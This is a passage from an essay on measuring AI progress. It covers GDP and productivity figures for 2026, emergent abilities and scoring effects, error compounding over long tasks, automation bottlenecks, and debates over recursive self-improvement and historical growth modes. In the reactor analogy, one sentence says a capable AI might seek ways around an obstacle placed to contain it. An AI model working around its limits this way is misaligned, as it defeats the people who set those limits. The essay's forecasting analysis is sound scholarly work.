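*Gross domestic product* (GDP) avoids this step by starting from the economy's total output. It is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. "Final" means that it includes a loaf of bread but doesn't count the baker's flour again. Dividing GDP by the hours people work gives *labour productivity*. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) also allows for machines and buildings:

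TFP growth = output growth − *α* × growth in capital − (1 − *α*) × growth in hours,

where *α* is capital's share of national income, often about a third. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4.5% and hours by 0.9%. Labour productivity then rises by about 2.1%, but TFP by only 3 − 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9%. The other 1.2 percentage points come from giving each worker more equipment.

Hanson's production function can apply to a whole country. GDP is closer to the country's ability to achieve goals, which includes its resources, and total factor productivity (TFP) is closer to how well it uses them. TFP is the output left over after subtracting the contribution of measured inputs, so it rises with better management as well as better technology, and it includes any errors in the other figures.

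Both measures leave out much of what people value. The developers in METR's trials write free software, so GDP includes little of its value directly, although companies may produce more by using it. GDP can even fall if someone asks a free chatbot a question they would have paid a lawyer to answer.

GDP also leaves out many harms. If cyberattacks lead households to buy security software, GDP includes the purchases but doesn't subtract the lost photographs or the worry.

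GDP also doesn't measure how income is distributed. If ten people each produce and earn $50,000, and then one gains $100,000 while the others lose $5,000 each, total income rises by 11% although nine people are poorer.

New and improved products also make it hard to compare output between years, because statisticians have to separate higher prices from better or more plentiful goods. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Suppose a subscription goes from $10 to $12. Statisticians have to estimate how much the new features are worth. If they are worth nothing, the increase is all inflation and output hasn't changed. If they are worth the full $2, prices haven't changed and each subscription represents 20% more output.

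A completely new product has no earlier price. Economists can estimate the price at which nobody would have bought it, but they can't observe that price directly. The problem with METR's engineer is a version of this one, and METR's two calculations correspond to long-established results about price indices.

### The AI boom in the 2026 figures

AI can raise GDP before it helps anyone produce anything, because building data centres counts as production. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated this effect for the United States with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which is not US production, so the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices, which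 encourages people to spend more, brought the total to about 0.6%.

Furman deliberately left out any gains from using AI. In his simulation, the data centres would have raised GDP just as much if nobody had switched them on, so the 0.3% doesn't measure what AI can do. He thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he had suggested that AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

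Other economists also find little effect so far. Frey (2026) notes in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* that US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. A measure that excludes the effect of working people and machines harder grew by only 0.2% over the year, though the two figures cover different periods and are not exactly comparable. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on productivity is still small, and that most of the pickup in productivity growth came before generative AI spread. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that by his calculation total factor productivity (TFP) had fallen in 2026.

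In the same year, AI apparently resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It asks whether the standard equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have smooth solutions, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer. Carollo and colleagues cite the result as an example of AI speeding up research. The result adds almost nothing to GDP, because anyone can read a published proof without paying. Even if the whole prize counted as output, it would be about three millionths of one per cent of a year's US production.

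Two explanations could account for such a large cognitive achievement having such small economic effects, and both may be partly right. The benefits may be real, but nobody pays for them or they are still to come, as is often the case with basic research. Or a shortage of this kind of thinking may not have been limiting production, as Vinding's second model implies. We can't yet judge from productivity figures, because Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI very little or not at all. If productivity is still growing at its old rate once firms use capable AI heavily, the second explanation will look much stronger.

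### Is money the least bad summary?

Despite such problems, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* defends economic figures as the least bad summary of AI progress. The price customers will pay for an upgraded model shows what the upgrade is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Lewis adds that test scores are only loosely connected to useful results. Time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's estimates of AI's effect on developers went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speed-up of about 20%. He also thinks that AI agents transformed programming without any visible change in the time horizon trend. Most accounts of AI changing the world involve drastic economic effects along the way, so he suggests that if productivity statistics don't show those effects, the transformation may not have happened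 yet.

Money also has the true zero that AI capability scores lack, so $20 is twice $10. But a dollar's value to someone depends on how much money they have. A rich diner might pay $1,000 for a restaurant table, while a poor family can afford only $50 for medicine. Adding up their spending counts the table 20 times as much as the medicine. The Human Development Index reduces this problem by taking the logarithm of income, so a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as one from $30,000 to $60,000.

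An AI company's revenue is an even less reliable guide to value. If competition cuts the price of a model by 90% and people use it twice as much, revenue falls by 80% even though users are better off. Revenue can also grow because technology companies buy from and invest in each other, one of several complications Lewis mentions. One commenter on his essay calls revenue "a pretty nice number", then notes that if the current trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's production in about three years.

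Lewis accepts that economic figures lag behind ability. Electric motors are a familiar example. Before electricity, a large central engine drove a factory's machines through belts. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate Banking Committee that electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only if manufacturers were willing to redesign the old one. Measured productivity can fall at first. Furman told Yicai that some firms are paying many employees to work out how to use AI without yet producing more. Most firms have not really begun to use it, but perhaps a tenth have already made large gains.

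Lewis replies that forecasters can extend economic trends just as they extend trends in test scores, which helps once a trend exists. Forecasters still need tests for early warning of a new ability, because the first economic figures may come years after the ability appears.

Output also comes from a whole system, and it can be impossible to divide the credit among its parts. Suppose a firm produces 100 units a day, and would produce 110 if it bought AI, 105 if it reorganised its work, and 150 if it did both. AI adds 10 units without the reorganisation and 45 with it, so neither number is AI's own contribution. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by giving AI the entire project, but this also means it leaves out teamwork.

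The figure of 150 is right for what the firm can do with its tools and organisation, because the ability to achieve goals includes both. But a manager deciding whether to buy the AI needs to know whether the firm will also reorganise, and a forecaster needs to know how many other firms will do so.

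## How steady gains in ability could produce sudden jumps in results

Steady improvement in AI could produce two kinds of sudden jump. The first is a change in what can be done. A bridge that is 95% finished carries no traffic, so months of steady building produce a sudden change on the day it opens. The second is a change only in the recorded result. If the pass mark is 50, a pupil whose exam mark rises from 49 to 51 goes from failing to passing but knows hardly any more than before.

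### All-or-nothing marking

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) began the best-known dispute about sudden jumps in AI. It called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted it. Wei and colleagues listed 137 examples, according to a review of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Another team found a sharp jump in three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%.

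The uneven gaps between these models' sizes make the change look more abrupt than it was. Going from 6 to 13 billion parameters is about one doubling, and going from 13 to 175 billion is nearly four. Accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling at first, then by about 19. That is still a marked acceleration, but without any models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, we can't tell whether accuracy climbed gradually or all at once.

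In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that emergent abilities might be a "mirage" created by the way researchers mark answers. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model has the same chance of getting each one right. If that chance rises from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33%, 59% and then 100%.

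Schaeffer and colleagues re-marked arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models by counting how many parts of each answer were wrong, and the scores then rose much more smoothly. They also used larger tests, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. By choosing a suitable scoring method, they made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that accuracy jumps sharply while the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

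Berti and colleagues think this argument goes too far. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000. Partial credit may therefore measure how much an answer looks right rather than how well the model adds. Schaeffer and colleagues also set a very strict test for emergence across a large set of benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst models had to be over 100 times the median gap between models of neighbouring sizes. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would reach only 8.5 on this measure. On a few tasks, including French-to-English translation, Wei and colleagues had found jumps even with partial credit.

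Later experiments looked for jumps during training. Du and colleagues trained three models of different sizes and tested them repeatedly as training progressed. On several benchmarks, scores stayed near chance until the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain point, and then rose quickly. The same thing happened when the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the right answer. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by prediction error instead of model size.

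In 2026 Zhao and colleagues found that luck could explain some of the jumps. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, varying only the random numbers used in training. On tasks such as counting, the models either mastered the task or failed, and the chance of success rose smoothly with size. Suppose that successful models score 90%, failures score 5%, and the chance of success rises in even steps from 10% to 90% over five sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size might see scores of 5%, 5%, 90%, 90% and 90%. That jump would be a real difference between the developer's models, but the average over many models of each size would climb steadily from about 14% to 82%.

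Sun and Wang examined over 5,700 models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. Their result is good evidence that AI models as a population improved gradually, but weaker evidence about any single family of models. If each family had a sharp transition at a different size, the average across families would still be smooth.

The evidence suggests that all-or-nothing marking exaggerates many jumps but doesn't create all of them. Most of the experiments that found real transitions used fairly small models, so they can't show how often such transitions happen in the largest models.

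All-or-nothing marking is sometimes the right choice. A teacher may reasonably give partial credit for a sum with one wrong digit, but a bank that pays $9,724 instead of $2,724 has made a serious mistake. When only a fully correct answer is useful, a sharp rise in accuracy means the model can accomplish much more, even if its underlying skill improved smoothly.

### Long chains of steps

The arithmetic of the five-digit answer also applies to a project with many steps. If one mistake at any step ruins the whole project, and the chance of a mistake is the same at each step, then

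chance of completing the project = *p*ⁿ,

where *p* is the chance of getting one step right and *n* is the number of steps.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

A model that improves from 95% to 99% on a test of single steps gains only four percentage points, but it makes one-fifth as many mistakes. That can make a nearly hopeless project of many steps feasible.

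The change can still be gradual over time. If a model starts at 95% per step and its error rate halves every year, its chance of completing the 100-step project rises from 0.6% to 8% after one year, 28% after two and 53% after three. Projects of different lengths also become feasible at different times, so the share of all projects that models can complete may rise gradually. A jump in total output would require many valuable projects of about the same length, or a sudden fall in the error rate.

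Better checking could sharply reduce a model's error rate. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 5% of steps but learns to catch and correct nine out of ten mistakes. Its effective error rate drops to 0.5%, and its chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected mistake rises from 0.6% to 61%.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that AI agents might fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time, as radioactive atoms decay at a constant rate. On this model, the chance of success is

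2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a time horizon of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. It would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, and 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute. A time horizon of many hours is therefore compatible with being too unreliable for work where failure is expensive.

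The simplest version of this model doesn't fit METR's finding that GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed at most tasks near its time horizon. If each of its six attempts at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only one task in 32. Evidently, some tasks contain a step that GPT-5 can't do, and others don't. Improving its average reliability would help little with the tasks it always fails, but learning one missing skill could make many of them possible at once.

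The same multiplication applies when each step belongs to a different worker, as in Garett Jones's example of making computer chips. The economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory in 1993, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each worker's accuracy matters more when the others are accurate, so an AI system's value to a firm can rise sharply when the rest of the firm's work improves. In a team of ten who are each right 90% of the time, replacing one person with a machine that is right 99% of the time raises the share of good products from 35% to 38%. If the other nine were right 99% of the time, the same replacement would raise it from 82% to 90%.

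Ord's and Kremer's calculations leave out repairs. If a person can take over when the AI gets stuck at step 60, the first 59 steps still save time, so better AI brings steadily larger savings. The threshold is sharpest where nobody can use a partly finished job or notice a mistake before it does damage.

### The last tasks to be automated

Even an AI that never makes mistakes may be able to do only part of a job. If a share *β* of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, a job that took one hour now takes 1 − *β* hours. The number of jobs a worker can finish in a day rises by a factor of

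1 / (1 − *β*).

This formula gives large gains only near the end. The gains also depend on how fast the automated work becomes:

| Share of work automated | Output if that work is instant | Output if it is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 100% | No limit | 10 times |

Suppose that each year AI makes another 1% of the original work instant. Output grows by 1% in the first year, by 2% in the year after half the work is automated, and by 11% in the year after 90% is. Output doubles in the year automation goes from 98% to 99%. A forecaster who watched only the first 50 years would see slow growth and might conclude that automation matters little.

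In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses this kind of calculation to argue against forecasts of runaway AI progress. He credits Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones with the point that speeding up nine-tenths of a process can make the whole process at most ten times faster. A tenfold limit can hold back runaway growth and still allow an enormous change, since a research team that worked ten times faster would do a decade's work in a year.

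Aghion, Jones and Jones also give an economic reason to expect the remaining tasks to matter more and more. When machines make some goods cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on whatever is still hard to produce. Farming, for example, has become far more productive since 1900 but is now a much smaller part of rich economies. Their model applies when automated tasks and the remaining ones can't easily replace each other. If customers will accept a cheap substitute for the scarce product, as many accepted recorded music instead of live performances, the bottleneck matters less.

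In the model, automation can also continue for a very long time without a jump. Suppose AI automates 2% of the *remaining* work each year, instead of one percentage point of the original work. Output then grows by about 2% every year. After a century, 87% of the work has been automated and growth is no faster than at the start. Aghion and colleagues use a similar result to explain how a long history of automation could be compatible with fairly steady growth.

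A jump in growth therefore depends on the order in which tasks become possible for AI. If the last tasks are much harder than the others, progress through them will be slow, and growth may never speed up. If one new ability, such as reliable memory or skilful hands, makes all the remaining tasks possible at once, output could rise very quickly. Most of that rise would come from the last ability, even if it was no harder to develop than earlier ones.

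The formula also assumes, optimistically, that workers whose tasks disappear move straight to the tasks that remain. If a firm's writers and its safety inspectors each do half of the work, and AI replaces only the writers, the firm can't double its output until the writers have trained as inspectors. In the meantime, an AI model's test scores could jump without any change in the firm's output.

### AI that improves AI

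With feedback, ability itself stops rising steadily. If AI can do AI research, better models can speed up the development of still better ones. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three ways this could happen, through better AI software, better chip technology and the production of more chips.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains the basic condition using the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. Each neutron led, on average, to *k* new ones. When *k* is below 1, one neutron produces a total of 1 / (1 − *k*) neutrons, counting itself. The total is 10 at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99, and unlimited at 1. This is the same formula as for automation. Because there is a threshold at *k* = 1, adding one more layer of uranium can turn a reaction that levels off into one that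 grows without limit.

The speed of the reaction depended on delays as well as on *k*. In the Chicago reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes because a few of them appeared late. Without that delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. In AI, a loop that runs through software could likewise be much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. One important difference he notes is that a capable AI might look for ways around an obstacle, while uranium does not push out a rod that absorbs its neutrons.

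For research, the condition has to allow for ideas becoming harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times AI efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Efficiency here means how many AI researchers of a given skill the world's existing chips can run. If AI does all the research, each doubling of the research total makes research 2^*r* times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as much work. It therefore takes 2 / 2^*r* times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three are as follows:

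| *r* | Time for the first four doublings of total research | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24 and 34 months | Slows down |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months | Steady percentage growth |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months | Speeds up |

Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1. With an *r* of 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall or something else must stop the process. The practical question is how far AI would improve before then.

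The calculation also assumes that AI does every essential part of the research. If people still do a tenth of it at their old pace, AI can make the research at most ten times faster overall. The feedback could therefore stay weak for years and become strong only when AI takes over the last tasks. A measured speed-up of AI research would show that AI is contributing to its own improvement, but not that *r* is above 1, because extra AI workers can raise the pace once without causing it to keep accelerating.

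There have been many weaker loops of this kind. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson points out that people have always used tools to improve other tools, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text the web relies on. But the team did not race ahead of everyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

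Yudkowsky replied that the loop was too weak, because better tools fed back only partly into the team's ability to invent. The bottleneck formula supports him. If typing, filing and sending messages took up a fifth of the team's time, making them instant would have sped up its work by only 25%. An AI that could do every part of the research would be a much stronger case. But Engelbart's experience is a good reason to ask what share of the work a new tool speeds up.

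### Does one ability have to improve everything?

Hanson's 2011 "betterness explosion", reprinted in Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, uses a joke to make a serious argument. Someone discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to improve their health, wealth and work habits, and then improves the theory itself. Soon they are so much better at everything that they can take over the world. The story is absurd because "better" describes how people judge things, and no single adjustment makes everything better at once. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" may similarly summarize many separate skills. He adds that most useful knowledge is specific, such as how one particular power station works, so a general insight improves only part of what people do.

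The philosopher David Chalmers had in effect answered this argument a year earlier. He argued that an explosion needs only one self-improving ability and other abilities that improve along with it, not a single factor that controls them all. An ability is self-improving if systems with more of it can design systems with proportionately more again. Programming might be the self-improving ability, and scientific reasoning one of the others. The two can be loosely linked, as long as enough improvement in programming eventually brings any given level of scientific reasoning.

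After this reply, the disagreement is about how strongly abilities are linked, which researchers can measure. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 but not in long-term memory storage, so some abilities can fall behind for years. Chalmers accepted that the strength of such links was an open question. He also pointed out that any explosion disappears if the measure is suitably rescaled, for example by taking its logarithm. A claim about explosive growth therefore needs a quantity with a meaningful scale, such as the time a research project takes.

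Hanson has other reasons for doubting that one small team could use such a loop to overtake the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints 15 of them, including that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research and that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support his points less strongly than he implies, and Muehlhauser agreed. The points are also mainly arguments against a *local* explosion, not against explosive growth of a whole economy of machines, which Hanson considers possible.

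### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad disputes the assumption that growth would continue for long enough. He argues that Chalmers supports self-improvement with a single example, the difference between what the computing pioneer Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. That example comes from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It also doesn't separate intelligence from skill at design, since some of Turing's equally clever contemporaries designed no computers. The criticism of the example is fair, but it doesn't show that *r* is below 1.

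His evidence that ideas become harder to find is more substantial. The United States approved over 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research as in 1971.

The computing figures, however, are compatible with very strong feedback. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort increased 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort thus went with about five doublings in the number of transistors, so *r* was roughly 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but chips improved faster than the difficulty grew. This estimate doesn't transfer directly to AI, because more transistors don't make an AI proportionately more able, and chip research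 needs expensive equipment as well as thinking.

Thorstad stresses that in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance. But whether gains look steady depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so steady growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that has grown exponentially, and METR's time horizon, published a year later, is an obvious candidate. It doesn't settle whether ability itself has grown exponentially, though, because nobody has shown that each additional hour represents the same gain in ability.

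Physical limits are his strongest reason for expecting any explosion to end. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them generates heat that is hard to remove. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026, which is a warning against extending a curve too far. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows far more efficient thinking than today's data centres achieve. Software could also improve a great deal without better chips, although AI researchers would need many existing chips to test their ideas and could run short.

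Thorstad also argues against something more extreme than a jump, namely machines becoming hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He rightly says that this would require rapid growth to last through many rounds of improvement, but a much shorter burst would be enough to break earlier trends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

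Fitting a century of progress into five years would require overcoming bottlenecks outside AI research. Progress would have to be 20 times as fast, which means cutting at least 95% of the time it now takes. That time includes building laboratories, running clinical trials and waiting for permits, as well as thinking.

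## Evidence of jumps in human history and past technology

People who expect a threshold in ability most often cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, puts the human brain at roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not learned to make fire. If a threefold difference in brain size made that much difference, a machine only moderately more intelligent than people might outperform them by a similar margin.

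Among other animals, power doesn't rise steadily with intelligence from one species to the next. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of the analogy, points out that chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards but don't dominate them, and that leopards quite often kill chimpanzees. Something changed between chimpanzees and modern humans, and people disagree about what it was.

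### Better brains or accumulated culture?

Yudkowsky thinks that individual minds improved a great deal, mostly through changes in how the brain works rather than in its size. Evolution can enlarge an organ fairly quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like ancestor, into a human, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. He sees no sign that these improvements became harder to find, since getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

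Yudkowsky also points out that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so a more efficient brain could have shrunk and done the same work with less. Brains grew instead, which implies that extra thinking was still worth the energy. If natural selection could achieve this by blind trial and error, he expects deliberate improvement of AI to achieve much more. This is reasonable evidence that extra thinking kept helping our ancestors survive and have children, but it doesn't show how much more each of them could accomplish.

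The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives most of the credit to culture in *The Secret of Our Success*. According to a commenter's summary in the same online discussion, Henrich argues that people are unusually good at copying each other, so useful methods can build up over many lifetimes. Lacking local knowledge, European explorers often died in places where the inhabitants lived comfortably. Some small, isolated societies lost the ability to make complex things such as boats because they had too few people to keep the skills alive, not because their members' brains had got worse.

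Vinding adds that the step can't be repeated. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal, and later improvements can only extend these. For example, a future mind may predict the motion of the planets slightly better than astronomers do, but that gain would be tiny compared with going from no physics to the physics we have. On this view, the gap between AI and people will not be like the one between people and chimpanzees.

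Yudkowsky accepts that people may have crossed such a threshold but doubts that they are far past it, because humans pass on knowledge slowly through speech and writing, whereas AI systems might copy whole skills perfectly. He also asks why such large gains followed the printing press if most of the benefit came from simply having language. The best answer, which he raises himself, is that the first small amount of sharing may be worth more than all later improvements to it. No one has measured which view is right. Still, Vinding's argument shows that the chimpanzee comparison alone can't establish that another step of the same size is possible.

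### When human power grew

The two accounts imply different timetables. If human power grew mainly because individual brains improved, it should have risen mostly while they were improving and then levelled off. If it grew mainly because of culture, it should have kept rising, probably faster, after brains stopped changing.

The archaeological record fits the second timetable better. Early humans used stone handaxes of much the same design for over a million years, although their brains grew considerably in that time. Skulls about as large as ours date from roughly 300,000 years ago, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people. Yet farming began only about 12,000 years ago, cities about 9,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago.

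We can't tell from a skull how the brain was organised, so an important change in how brains worked could have come after the change in size. Foragers already had some power, since they had spread from Africa to Australia and the Americas before anyone farmed. All of this probably required better brains, because no chimpanzee raised among people has learned physics. It also required other people's knowledge, since a person raised without it couldn't have invented physics. We can't neatly divide the credit between the two, just as we can't when a firm gains most from AI only by also reorganising its work.

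The capacity for language may well have been a threshold, but its largest effects took hundreds of thousands of years to appear, too slowly for people living then to notice a jump. An AI system might not face the same delay, because it can start with the knowledge that people have written down.

### Growth modes in world output

Researchers can look for jumps in estimates of total world output. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the last two million years as a few long eras, or *growth modes*, each with its own steady growth rate. In a 2000 revision, Hanson fitted two models to the estimates. The first adds together four economies that grow at different rates. The second combines three and allows the change from one to the next to be either sharp or gradual.

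| Growth mode | Doubling time, four-part model | Doubling time, three-part model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Early industry | 58 years | (not separate) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In Hanson's preferred three-part model, farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He suggested that another change of similar size could come within a century, after which world output would double about every two weeks. Two or three earlier accelerations are very few to extrapolate from, and they don't show what would cause the next one.

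A rival description has no separate eras, only a growth rate that rises as the economy gets larger:

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*,

where *Y* is world output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated *B* at 0.55 from figures going back to 10,000 BC. Every doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46, so each doubling takes only 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next three take 68, 47 and 32, and infinitely many would fit into about 315 years.

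Economists can explain such acceleration fairly easily. A larger population has more ideas, which everyone can then use, and the better technology that results supports a still larger population. Roodman's model, which allows for random shocks such as epidemics, gives a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite. He knows this is physically impossible, but takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that a great acceleration or a collapse is therefore less far-fetched than it seems.

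### How good are the estimates?

Both models rely on very uncertain numbers. Nobody recorded output for most of history, so the economist Brad De Long estimated it from population, assuming a simple relation between how fast population grew and how much each person produced. The population figures are rough too. De Long's figures for before 10,000 BC came from speculations already 40 years old. Hanson replaced them with newer estimates, including one based on genetic evidence of a population of about 10,000 two million years ago.

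With such data, it is hard to tell separate growth modes from continuous acceleration. According to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, it is undisputed that growth has been by far the fastest since the Industrial Revolution, but either explanation could account for this. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the claim that growth tended to rise from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Radiocarbon dates, which roughly indicate a region's population, suggest that growth accelerated at different times in different places as farming arrived. Adding up these regional changes could make world growth look smoother than growth was in any single region.

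Hanson's three-part model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple curve of continuous acceleration, but it has more adjustable parameters, which would improve the fit even if separate growth modes had never existed. Most of the historical figures also fall close to the middle of the range Roodman's model predicts. A good fit to the past is therefore weak evidence for either model, and predictions about later years are a better test.

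### The slowdown since the 1960s

Vinding's main evidence against a coming explosion is that world growth has slowed, from an average of more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. He adds that the economy has doubled roughly three times since 1960, and that earlier runs of three doublings had always brought faster growth. The three doublings before the Industrial Revolution, for example, took from about 600 BC to 1715. He considers the slowdown only weak evidence that growth will stay slow.

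More recent figures don't show a recovery. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.2% for that year and 3.1% for 2026, and its method usually gives slightly higher figures than the one behind Vinding's numbers. Furman estimates that the data-centre boom has added too little to US output to make much difference.

These figures are strong evidence against simple extrapolation. With Roodman's *B* of 0.55, three doublings of output should have roughly tripled the growth rate, from about 5% to about 16%, but it fell by two-fifths. The predicted date also depends heavily on the starting growth rate. If the same equation starts from the actual 2019 rate of about 3%, without random shocks, output becomes infinite around 2080 rather than 2047. Earlier forecasts of this kind have failed. Hanson's best simple curve reached infinity in 2004, and the date given by the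 1960 population model, 13 November 2026, has also passed.

Hanson's own model also did badly. It put the midpoint of the change from farming to industrial growth in 2020, when its formula gives a growth rate halfway between those of the two modes, or about 5.5% a year. Actual growth was little more than half that. *Historical economic growth trends*, from the research group AI Impacts, likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has been far below the long-term trend.

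The slowdown is less useful for judging what AI could do, because much of it has causes that AI might remove. World population grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s but a little over 1% in the 2010s, which accounts for over a third of the slowdown. In earlier centuries, extra output supported more people, whose ideas raised output further. As countries became rich, their people had fewer children, and this loop weakened. Machines that could do nearly all human work would restore it, since firms could turn extra output directly into extra workers. Yudkowsky describes an early model by Hanson in which computers can replace skilled workers and the economy then doubles within months. The result depends on machines being able to do the last essential tasks, as in other models of automation.

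Some of the fast growth of the 1960s also came from countries such as Japan catching up with richer ones, which a country can do only once. Growth in the richest countries has been much steadier. In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman. This steadiness is some evidence against an imminent explosion in growth, since computers and many other important inventions did not lastingly change the rate.

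Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* replies that history contains other slowdowns, each of which ended in a burst of innovation. This is true, but it doesn't answer Vinding's point about doublings, because output hardly grew during some earlier slowdowns, even though they lasted centuries. However, his three doublings are a single episode, and the older figures are too rough to rule out a similar one earlier. Although growth rates have changed enormously in the past, this doesn't show that another change is due.

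Whether the earlier changes were jumps depends on what counts as a short time. In Hanson's four-part model, the move to industrial growth took about 170 years, from 1730 to 1903. That was longer than anyone's lifetime, but only a fifth of the farming economy's doubling time. At 3% growth, the world economy now doubles in about 23 years, so a transition of the same relative length would take less than five years.

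### Measuring jumps in technology

Technologies have far better records than the ancient economy. AI Impacts collected around 90 suggestions of sudden advances and looked for figures to test them. Its researchers measured each advance by how many years of earlier progress it was worth, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains. For a trend that had been rising in a straight line, the formula is

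size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For trends that grew by a steady percentage, the researchers compared percentage growth instead. They called a jump *large* if it was at least 100 years, and *robust* if it clearly broke an established trend rather than a noisy or patchy one.

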